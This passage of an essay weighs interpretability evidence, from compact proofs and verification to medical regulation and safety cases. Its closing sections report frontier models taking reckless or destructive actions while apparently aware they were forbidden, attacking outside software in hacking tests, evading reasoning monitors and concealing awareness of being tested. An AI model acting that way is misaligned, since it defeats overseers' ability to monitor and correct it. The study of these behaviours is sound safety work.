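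Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of Kumar's co-authors, have since measured a related drawback in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, which studies how networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Their simplest case is the function $y=|x|$, whose graph is a V. They built one kind of network by hand so that a single weight controls the slope of both arms, and trained the other kind from scratch.

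1. Start with networks that fit the whole V.
2. Train them on the right arm only, towards a different slope.
3. Train them back to the original slope, still on the right arm only.
4. Repeat many times, then measure the error on the left arm.

In the hand-built network, the left arm moves with the right one and returns with it. The networks trained from scratch don't link the arms this way, and their left arms deteriorated far more. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on images. But the advantage depends on whether the new examples suit the network's organisation. Examples that break the symmetry or change the slope too much can destroy the advantage.

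A network with tidy internals may also be wrong. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1 the V is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent either pattern in a perfectly unified way, and no test inside that range would distinguish them. At $x=2$, the V gives 2 and the wave gives 0. An analyst who found either network's internals elegant would still need to know which pattern the data follow outside that range.

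*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring generalisation. It adds a "unified factored organizer", a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the main network's internal activity. The main network is trained both to solve its task and to keep its activity regular enough to compress. The paper tests this on a small transformer that learns division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with a finite number of problems. Transformers typically master the training problems long before they can solve the others. In one run without the organiser, the transformer fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to get 99 per cent of the held-out problems right. With the organiser, the median transformer reached that accuracy in about one twelfth as many steps.

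The transformer generalised much sooner with the organiser, but it also reached 99 per cent without it, so the result doesn't show that an untidy network generalises worse in the end. The count of training steps also leaves out the organiser's own training. Sheppard and colleagues say only that their results "hint at" wider benefits.

### Features that score well and help little

Features from sparse autoencoders get high interpretability scores, but features from random networks score nearly as high. Practical tests are more demanding because they compare the features with whatever an engineer would otherwise use.

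Three such tests appeared in 2025, and all were discouraging. SAEBench, a benchmark covering more than 200 sparse autoencoders, found that better scores on the standard metrics did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. AxBench compared ways of steering a language model's output towards a chosen concept. According to Orgad and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning often outperformed interpretability methods. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, simple probes on the model's raw activations generalised better to new kinds of request than probes on autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

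The setup of these comparisons favors the simpler methods, however. Prompts and probes both require a concept that someone has already named, and probes also need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds features without a concept specified in advance, so its main use may be to suggest concepts that nobody had thought of. An auditor who found a feature for printed markers this way could then test for the markers with ordinary methods.

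There are also some practical successes. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve, a set of autoencoders trained on computer code. Researchers used its features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) to improve a model's performance on code containing such expressions. But these interventions don't work equally well on every input, so an engineer who steers a model this way has to test it on many inputs, just as after fine-tuning.

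Orgad and colleagues propose that interpretability methods presented as useful should routinely be required to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. That seems right for changing or monitoring a model. It is less obviously right for evidence about robustness, where the method has to outperform a behavioural test.

### Readable models that are just as accurate

All these studies examine networks that nobody designed to be readable. Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people should not use such networks for many important decisions. She holds that a carefully built readable model is often as accurate as an opaque one on tabular data, where each row is a person and each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. In her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary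 score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect more such cases. When a great many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, some of them are probably simple. D'Amour and colleagues treated this abundance as a danger because a team might pick a brittle model by chance, while Rudin treats it as an opportunity to pick one that people can check. For example, no doctor would accept the marker model if it were written as the rule "if there is a marker, pneumonia", however good its test score.

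The argument is weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor, and a short list of rules about pixels would be neither readable nor accurate. Usually a neural network first has to turn the pixels into meaningful quantities. Concept bottleneck models do this, and Lee and colleagues describe one that assessed knee X-rays significantly better after experts corrected the concepts it had detected. But that improvement requires an expert for each image.

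DINOv3 is the most encouraging case among vision transformers. Colin and colleagues found that it was one of the most capable of their six models and also among the more readable foundation models, perhaps because its training encourages features that are active in small areas of the image. Whether there is a trade-off seems to depend on what people mean by readable. Forcing units to be selective reduced performance in Leavitt and Morcos's networks, but a rule list for tabular data may perform as well as a less readable model.

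### When the metric becomes the target

Choosing models for readability, or training them to be readable, can raise a metric more than the property it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Suppose a hospital has 100 candidate pneumonia models and buys the one whose saliency maps overlap most with the lungs. If overlap and robustness are normally distributed across the candidates with correlation $\rho$, a model whose overlap is $k$ standard deviations above average has an expected robustness of

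$$\mathbb{E}[\text{robustness}\mid\text{overlap}=k]=\rho k$$

standard deviations above average. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 above average on overlap. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the hospital can expect a model 1.25 standard deviations more robust than average, or half of what the metric suggests. If $\rho$ is zero, it gets an impressive score and an average model.

Training on the metric is riskier, because $\rho$ describes models that weren't trained to score well on it. If a supplier rewards overlap during training, the model may learn to produce it in a way unrelated to robustness, and past correlations are then no evidence that the new model is robust. For example, training a network for clear gradients doesn't guarantee robustness. Maps can also score higher without any change to the model, as they did on ROAR after blurring.

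Leavitt and Morcos ran one of the few experiments that trained networks directly on a readability score, in this case class selectivity, and measured the effect on accuracy. Selectivity rose as intended and accuracy fell. A unit can score very high without being much of a detector if it stays silent for nearly every image and responds faintly to a few images of one class. They checked for this and found that most units were still active for at least 80 per cent of inputs, even after accuracy had clearly fallen.

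Zimmermann and colleagues released their data partly so that others could build automatic readability scores and train models to improve them. Because of a flaw that Colin and colleagues later found, such training could have raised the score by making the wrong image easier to rule out, without helping people understand the units any better.

Colin and colleagues suggest aiming for features that are active in compact regions. Across their six models, compactness had a correlation of 0.91 with the clicking score. But Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship between how concentrated an individual unit's activity was and how well people understood it. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, even if compactness distinguishes six existing models, adding it to a model may not make that model readable. Colin and colleagues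 agree that the effect on capability needs a direct test.

A supplier may also have a motive to mislead, and can make a model's explanations look harmless without changing its predictions. A buyer who scores explanations should therefore keep at least one measure that the supplier has neither trained on nor used to choose the model. Sheppard and colleagues did something similar when they trained the transformer to have regular internals but judged it by its accuracy on held-out problems, which regular internals alone could not have raised.

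## When an explanation can be turned into a proof

A supplier can train a model to score well on an explanation metric, but it cannot validly prove that a model meets a requirement the model breaks. Some researchers have therefore tried to turn explanations into proofs, and have so far succeeded for very small networks and for single parts of larger ones.

### Property, inputs and derivation

Proving that a model is correct or robust requires stating a precise property, defining the set of inputs for which it should hold, and showing that it holds for every input in that set. This is easy for a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The property is that the output equals the largest number, and a computer can check all of the about 16.8 million possible sequences. For the pneumonia model, nobody can write down the property of correctness, because no formula picks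 out the arrays of pixels that show pneumonia. The team can at most prove something related, for example that no small change to a certain X-ray alters the model's answer.

A heat map covers one image, with no statement of what the model should do on other images and no argument that its weights guarantee that behavior. A circuit diagram is closer to what a proof needs because it describes a computation, but it doesn't usually include a list of the inputs it covers or a limit on what the rest of the network can contribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that the field still has no general logic for moving from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms.

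### Finding the largest of four numbers

Jason Gross and colleagues built proofs from an explanation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four numbers. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, and on average the networks answer about 99.92 per cent of sequences correctly. The head attends more to larger numbers, and the network outputs the number that gets the most attention. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number ten below the largest gets less than a two-hundred-thousandth as much.

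For their proofs, people first prove once that a program can never overstate the accuracy of any network with this design. A computer then runs the program on one network's weights to get a lower bound on its accuracy, and the number of operations measures the length of the proof. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, the bound is still valid but low.

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64.

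A shorter proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, the program checks simplified versions that keep 40 as the largest number and 25 as the last, and contain at most one other value, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. If the network answers 40 for all of these, it must also answer 40 for the original. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers.

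Even shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time. Because the attention head gives almost no weight to numbers far below the largest, the program can treat them all as if they were the least favourable one. The table gives the average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
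| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, parts bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a cruder bound on one leftover error | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee gets weaker. A buyer who needed 90 per cent accuracy could accept the 95.3 per cent proof and avoid nearly all of the computation. The 70.2 per cent proof would not show that the network meets the requirement, although it easily does.

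### How unexplained error accumulates

The guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because the calculation treats the largest number as odd for one part and even for the other. Tracking how such contributions vary together raised the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

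Many small errors cause a bigger problem, because a proof must allow for the worst case. If a network contains 10,000 unexplained errors of size 0.001, and each is equally likely to push a score up or down, they will typically add up to about 0.1. In the worst case they all push the same way and add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 1, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly right.

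Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The table that determines the head's attention is the product of several matrices, and one simple pattern, the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of it, so replacing the table with that pattern leaves only a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, even a very good explanation of a deep network might not lead to a useful proof.

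### Proofs as a test of explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of proof to compare explanations of the same networks. Its main networks have one hidden layer. They take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 inputs are possible.

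When the researchers turned an earlier explanation into a proof, it guaranteed nothing for any of 100 networks. In their own explanation, an idealised network treats every pair of rearrangements alike, so running it once is enough to check all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the differences could reduce the lead by 6, the program counts that input as wrong.

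This guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out not to work as the explanation described. Causal interventions had been less revealing. Other researchers had used them to support the earlier explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true. However, a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the program may have underestimated the network's accuracy.

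The networks that find a maximum contain no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple nonlinear units that makes up a large part of most transformers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, produced guarantees for one in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that each of the block's 512 units acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the integral

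$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. A program can calculate an upper bound on the gap between the rectangles and the true area from the rectangles' widths and the steepness of the curve, without running the block on all 3,481 pairs. This bounds the block's error but not the accuracy of the whole network.

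### Guarantees that need no explanation

Other methods can certify robustness without anyone knowing how a network works. One is randomized smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, and suppose $p$ is above one half. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

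$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $R\approx 0.64$. If $p=0.99$, $R$ rises to about 1.16.

These are small distances. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 greys. Turning a corner patch of 100 pixels from black to white has length 10, so the certificate doesn't cover printing the clinic's marker on an X-ray. To cover it with $p=0.99$, the team would need $\sigma\approx 4.3$, which is enough noise to make the image unreadable.

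The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. It has a small chance of being wrong because the team has to estimate $p$ from samples. Like any measure of stability alone, it holds whether or not the answer is right.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard problem in neural-network verification. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier analyzes the network to determine whether any of those inputs leads to an unsafe output. Verifiers can give an exact answer for networks built from ReLU units, but they often save time by calculating bounds on the outputs instead. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier may fail to certify a safe network.

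A verifier could handle the marker better than smoothing does. The team could hold an X-ray fixed except for the 100 corner pixels and use the verifier to check whether any combination of values for those pixels changes the diagnosis. If none does, the team has proved that the model's diagnosis of that X-ray doesn't depend on the corner, which no heat map could show. The team would have to repeat the check for other X-rays, and the check wouldn't cover exposure settings.

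| Method | What it guarantees | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from a mechanism | Accuracy is at least a certain value | All inputs in a fully specified distribution |
| Randomized smoothing | The majority answer stays the same | All inputs within distance $R$ of a given one |
| Verification | No unsafe output occurs | All inputs in a specified region, often around a given one |

### Larger models

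Researchers have also begun to apply verification to explanations. Hadad and colleagues run a vision model and a proposed circuit side by side on the same input, and ask a verifier to show that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every image $z$ within a set distance of given examples, where $f_C$ is the circuit's output, $f_G$ the model's, and $\delta$ the permitted difference. They report that circuits found in the usual way, by testing samples, can stop matching the model after even infinitesimal changes to the image. Their own circuits come with a guarantee that this won't happen within the region. But the guarantee is about the circuit's faithfulness, not the model's correctness.

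For language models, the certificates cover single components. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies facts about attention in pretrained transformers, such as which positions a head attends to most, for all inputs in a limited neighbourhood. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for a model's layers. They calculate how far a stand-in could differ from the layer it imitates when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Their main results are for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

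At an early layer, they could certify that no value in the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1, about as much as the synonyms changed the model's own activations. The gap grew in later layers, and they doubted that the features there still meant anything. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind shrank its certified gap by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 most active features would stay among the most active when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21 per cent of the time.

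Verifiers cannot yet follow a sentence through all of GPT-2, so for these certificates Ladner and Althoff built a separate set of possible activations for each layer from the reworded sentences they had tried. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both proofs of accuracy and verified circuits as still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. The networks whose accuracy researchers have bounded using a mechanism, on the maximum and rearrangement tasks, have a single layer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) builds a known program into a transformer's attention to make verification easier, but its guarantees also concern circuits on a declared set of inputs, not whole language models.

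### Assuming independence instead of the worst

If worst-case assumptions ruin these proofs, one remedy is to drop those assumptions. An analyst could treat the 10,000 small errors as independent unless she has reason to think they are related, and estimate their total as about 0.1. Researchers call this a heuristic argument, which uses the network's structure to produce an estimate without a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to avoid the build-up of errors, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has made it the focus of its work.

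ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start from the input distribution and approximate the averages, spreads and correlations of each layer's activations in turn, plus some measures of how far the activations depart from a bell curve. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computing. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

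The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. Drawing 5,695 samples would almost always produce no such event. This would be useful to an auditor, because neither tests nor current proofs can reveal much about very rare failures in a large model.

But trained networks are much harder, because training creates connections that an estimator misses if it presumes independence. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. If a single phrase in the input triggers all three, it could be as high as $10^{-6}$, a trillion times more.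 ARC proposes giving the estimator an explanation of the network that includes such connections, and conjectures that an adequate explanation always exists.

Finding that explanation is the unsolved part. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also thinks ARC will have to watch the network being trained, since it may be possible to scramble finished weights so thoroughly that nobody can recover their structure. A hospital that buys a finished model would need the supplier's help to see how it was trained.

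I doubt that heuristic arguments belong between evidence and proof yet. In a compact proof, a mistaken explanation can only weaken the bound, but in a heuristic argument it can produce a precise estimate that is badly wrong. So researchers would have to measure how often the estimates are wrong, as with any other interpretability signal. Wu and colleagues did this for random networks by comparing their estimates with about 17 billion samples. For trained networks, researchers could start with failures common enough to count, although good estimates of those would still leave some doubt about the rare ones.

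## Weighing interpretability evidence in approval decisions

Nobody can yet prove that a pneumonia model will diagnose patients correctly, so a hospital deciding whether to use one has to rely on weaker evidence. An AI company deciding whether to release a language model is in the same position. Both can use behavioural tests and interpretability signals, but people disagree about how much the signals should count.

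### Validation or explanation in medicine

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods cannot tell a doctor whether to trust a model's answer about a particular patient. Even if a heat map highlights the right part of a lung, it does not show which of the many features there the model used. Doctors are likely to assume that it used the one they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They accept that explanations can help developers audit a model over many cases.

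A year earlier, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, arguing that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support systems threatens core ethical values in medicine. They are partly concerned about informed consent, since patients may want to know the basis for a recommendation before they agree to treatment. Rudin would avoid the dispute by using interpretable models where possible.

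The evidence favours Ghassemi and colleagues' view that an explanation does not show that a particular answer is right. In the Oxford ultrasound study, for example, explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence without clearly improving their estimates. The argument from consent still holds, because it does not treat the explanation as evidence of accuracy. But it requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, or patients will consent for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

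Validation can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works on the outside data, which may have happened with some of the COVID-19 models. Explanations can therefore still be useful in the way Ghassemi and colleagues accept, where developers look across many images for a suspicious cue and then test it.

Regulators have mostly asked for information about performance. In 2024, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as the degree to which people receive suitable information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". A manufacturer can therefore be transparent about a device that nobody can explain, as long as users learn how well it works and for whom. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug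 Administration (FDA) also recommended that manufacturers report performance by patient subgroup.

American law gives explanations a larger role in deciding whether software is regulated as a medical device. Software that supports a clinician's decision can be exempt if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and the software meets other conditions. Software that analyses medical images is not eligible, so the FDA would regulate the pneumonia model however well it explained its answers.

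### Separate duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats transparency and reliability as separate duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout its life. The duties overlap in the instructions for use, where the provider must state how accurate the system is.

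Meeting one duty does not satisfy the other. A faithful map of the marker model would help a hospital interpret its answers but would not make them more accurate. If a model were reliable but nobody could follow its instructions, the hospital would have trouble interpreting its accurate answers.

Article 14 adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the article sets no threshold for fidelity and specifies no way to check it. On a permissive reading, a provider could comply with saliency maps, even ones that hardly change when someone scrambles the network.

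These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the later date to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. As originally adopted, the Act put medical devices that need outside assessment in the second group.

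### Safety cases

A regulator who receives a validation study, a set of stress tests and a folder of heat maps still has to work out what they jointly establish. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a safety case for this. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. For the pneumonia model, a small one might look like this:

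- **Main claim:** the model finds at least 80 per cent of pneumonia cases among adults at this hospital, on its present X-ray machines.
- **First supporting claim:** it does so today. The evidence is a validation study on the hospital's own patients.
- **Second supporting claim:** its answers do not depend on irrelevant cues that may change. The evidence is a set of stress tests and an ablation.
- **Third supporting claim:** staff will notice if it gets worse. The evidence is a monitoring plan and a trial of the alarm.
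- **Argument:** if the model works now, does not depend on anything likely to change, and staff would catch a decline, the hospital can rely on it.

A critic can accept all the evidence and still reject the argument, for instance because the stress tests covered too few cues. Writing the argument down lets readers see where the critic disagrees.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence into seven families. The mechanistic family includes attributions, feature tracing and causal path analysis. By their classification, only six studies explicitly used mechanistic evidence, while about forty used behavioural tests.

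Mechanistic evidence fits best in a root-cause argument. Developers list the failures they have observed, propose competing explanations, use ablations and other experiments to choose between them, remove the cause, and check that the failures stop. This supports the narrow claim that a known fault had a particular cause and that the developers have dealt with it.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues also list qualities that evidence of every kind should have. Applied to an ablation on the pneumonia model, they would mean roughly the following:

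- **Independence:** someone other than the supplier ran the experiment, or it does not share its data and assumptions with the rest of the evidence.
- **Coverage:** the images include every machine and patient group that the claim mentions.
- **Recency:** the experiment used the version of the model that the hospital will install.
- **Reproducibility:** another team gets the same result with new images.
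- **Representativeness:** the images resemble those of the hospital's actual patients.

Coverage and representativeness can come apart. A random sample of 1,000 patients is representative but may contain almost nobody with a pacemaker.

The list is open-ended, and a safety case that uses interpretability evidence needs to add at least evidence about the method itself, such as how often it reveals planted shortcuts and raises false alarms. Suppose an independent team applies a method to the current model on a large, representative set of images, and a second team reproduces its maps exactly. If the method behaves like an edge detector, the maps have every quality already on the list but contain no information about the model.

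Arguments from similarity need the same care. In one example from Lee, Zhu and colleagues, a new diagnostic tool has the same design and data pipeline as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developers infer that the new tool is safe. That inference is reasonable if the network is unchanged but much weaker if the developers retrained it, because D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a system with similar scores could behave differently under stress.

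*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, takes the stricter position that mechanistic findings do not certify a model's overall safety. It treats each finding as specific to the model versions and type of intervention tested, and says researchers should validate internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety metrics. It also recommends reporting capability, behavioural robustness and disclosure separately, because a single safety score would hide which of them is weak.

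Mechanistic evidence can still have a place in a safety case. An ablation can support the claim that exposure settings caused certain false alarms, and that claim can support a larger one, but the ablation cannot support the safety case's main claim alone. Barez and colleagues likewise see interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

### What developers report about frontier models

Companies that build the most capable language models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests where interpretability evidence belongs in such reports. It divides the risk that a model will misbehave on its own into means, motive and opportunity, all of which are required for harm. Interpretability results appear under motive, next to logs of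 observed misbehaviour and tests that tempt the model to break a rule. Under this scheme, a company with reassuring evidence about a model's motives would still have to report what the model can do and what it has access to.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an experiment on evaluation awareness. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use, so Anthropic inhibited the internal representations associated with being tested and reran its automated behavioural audits. According to the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from deployers, while other results changed little.

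Anthropic suggested that the ordinary tests may make the model look safer than it is, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz remarks that finding out which is right should not be hard. One way would be to measure the same representations during real attempts at misuse. If they are as active there as in the tests, that supports the second reading.

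In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware" at the time that these actions were transgressive. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model did not always say so when it was aware of being tested.

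If the finding about transgression is right, the model already represents forbidden actions as forbidden, so teaching it which actions are forbidden would not help much. How far to trust the finding depends on what the measurement detected. For the earlier Mythos Preview, according to the website *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A feature with the first label might be active whenever the model gets around an access control, even when the user has authorised it. To show that the feature tracks the violation, researchers would have to compare its activity during the same action with and without permission.

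Both of Anthropic's results made its models look less safe than behaviour alone had suggested. Selective reporting is a less likely explanation for such results, because a developer has little reason to look for unfavourable evidence about its own product. Agreement between reassuring results needs more scrutiny. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators of that model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

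OpenAI relies heavily on written reasoning. It released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which an observer, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. In adversarial tests, Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

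The reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. In one test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on apparently independent grounds. However, it acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. On average, monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when given only actions and outputs, but worse when given everything.

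OpenAI released Astra anyway because it did better than Sol on behavioural tests of alignment. One test gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

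The second result depends partly on monitorability, because the monitor judged misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning. The monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour if Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would still produce these figures if it were 47 per cent as likely to catch Astra as to catch Sol ($34/73\approx 0.47$). The decline in monitorability could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, since many serious violations are visible in a model's actions. The test with the forbidden shortcut is better evidence on this point, because it counts what the models did.

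Other evaluators were less reassured. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The same model had never taken the forbidden shortcut in another test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicion of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

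OpenAI revised the card six days after the release to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also wrote that if monitorability keeps falling in future models, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations.

Seth and Sankarapu think that regulators need such internal evidence to establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model without one. They think behavioural tests are enough to establish specified bounds on robustness. That seems right for changes that somebody has listed and tried, but it is less convincing for changes that nobody has thought of, where the behavioural record has a similar gap.

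Internal monitors also have limits. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 91 per cent of flagged responses will be false alarms. The probes also need access to a model's activations, which outside evaluators usually lack. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding probes, activation swaps and comparisons of a model before and after training to the voluntary agreements under which developers already let outsiders test unreleased models.

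### One decision worked through

Suppose a hospital is considering a pneumonia model. It wants the model to find at least 80 per cent of cases and raise no more than 120 false alarms per 1,000 patients (both numbers are invented). Next spring the hospital will replace its X-ray machines with ones that use a different exposure setting, so it has to decide whether to use the model now and whether to keep using it after the change.

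| Evidence | Result | What it can change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside validation on 1,000 current patients | The model finds 180 of 200 cases and raises 80 false alarms | Approval for the present machines | Small groups, new machines |
| Stress tests on 200 images that the model correctly calls healthy | A printed marker changes 2 answers, a blank patch 2, and the new exposure setting 30 | Approval for the new machines | Changes that nobody tried |
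| Attribution audit of 300 images | The maps highlight nothing outside the lungs | Very little, though a suspicious cue would have led to another test | Cues spread across the whole lung |
| Ablation of the internal signal for exposure | It reverses 24 of the 30 errors, but the model then finds only 170 of the 200 cases | The choice of repair | Whether a repaired model will work |

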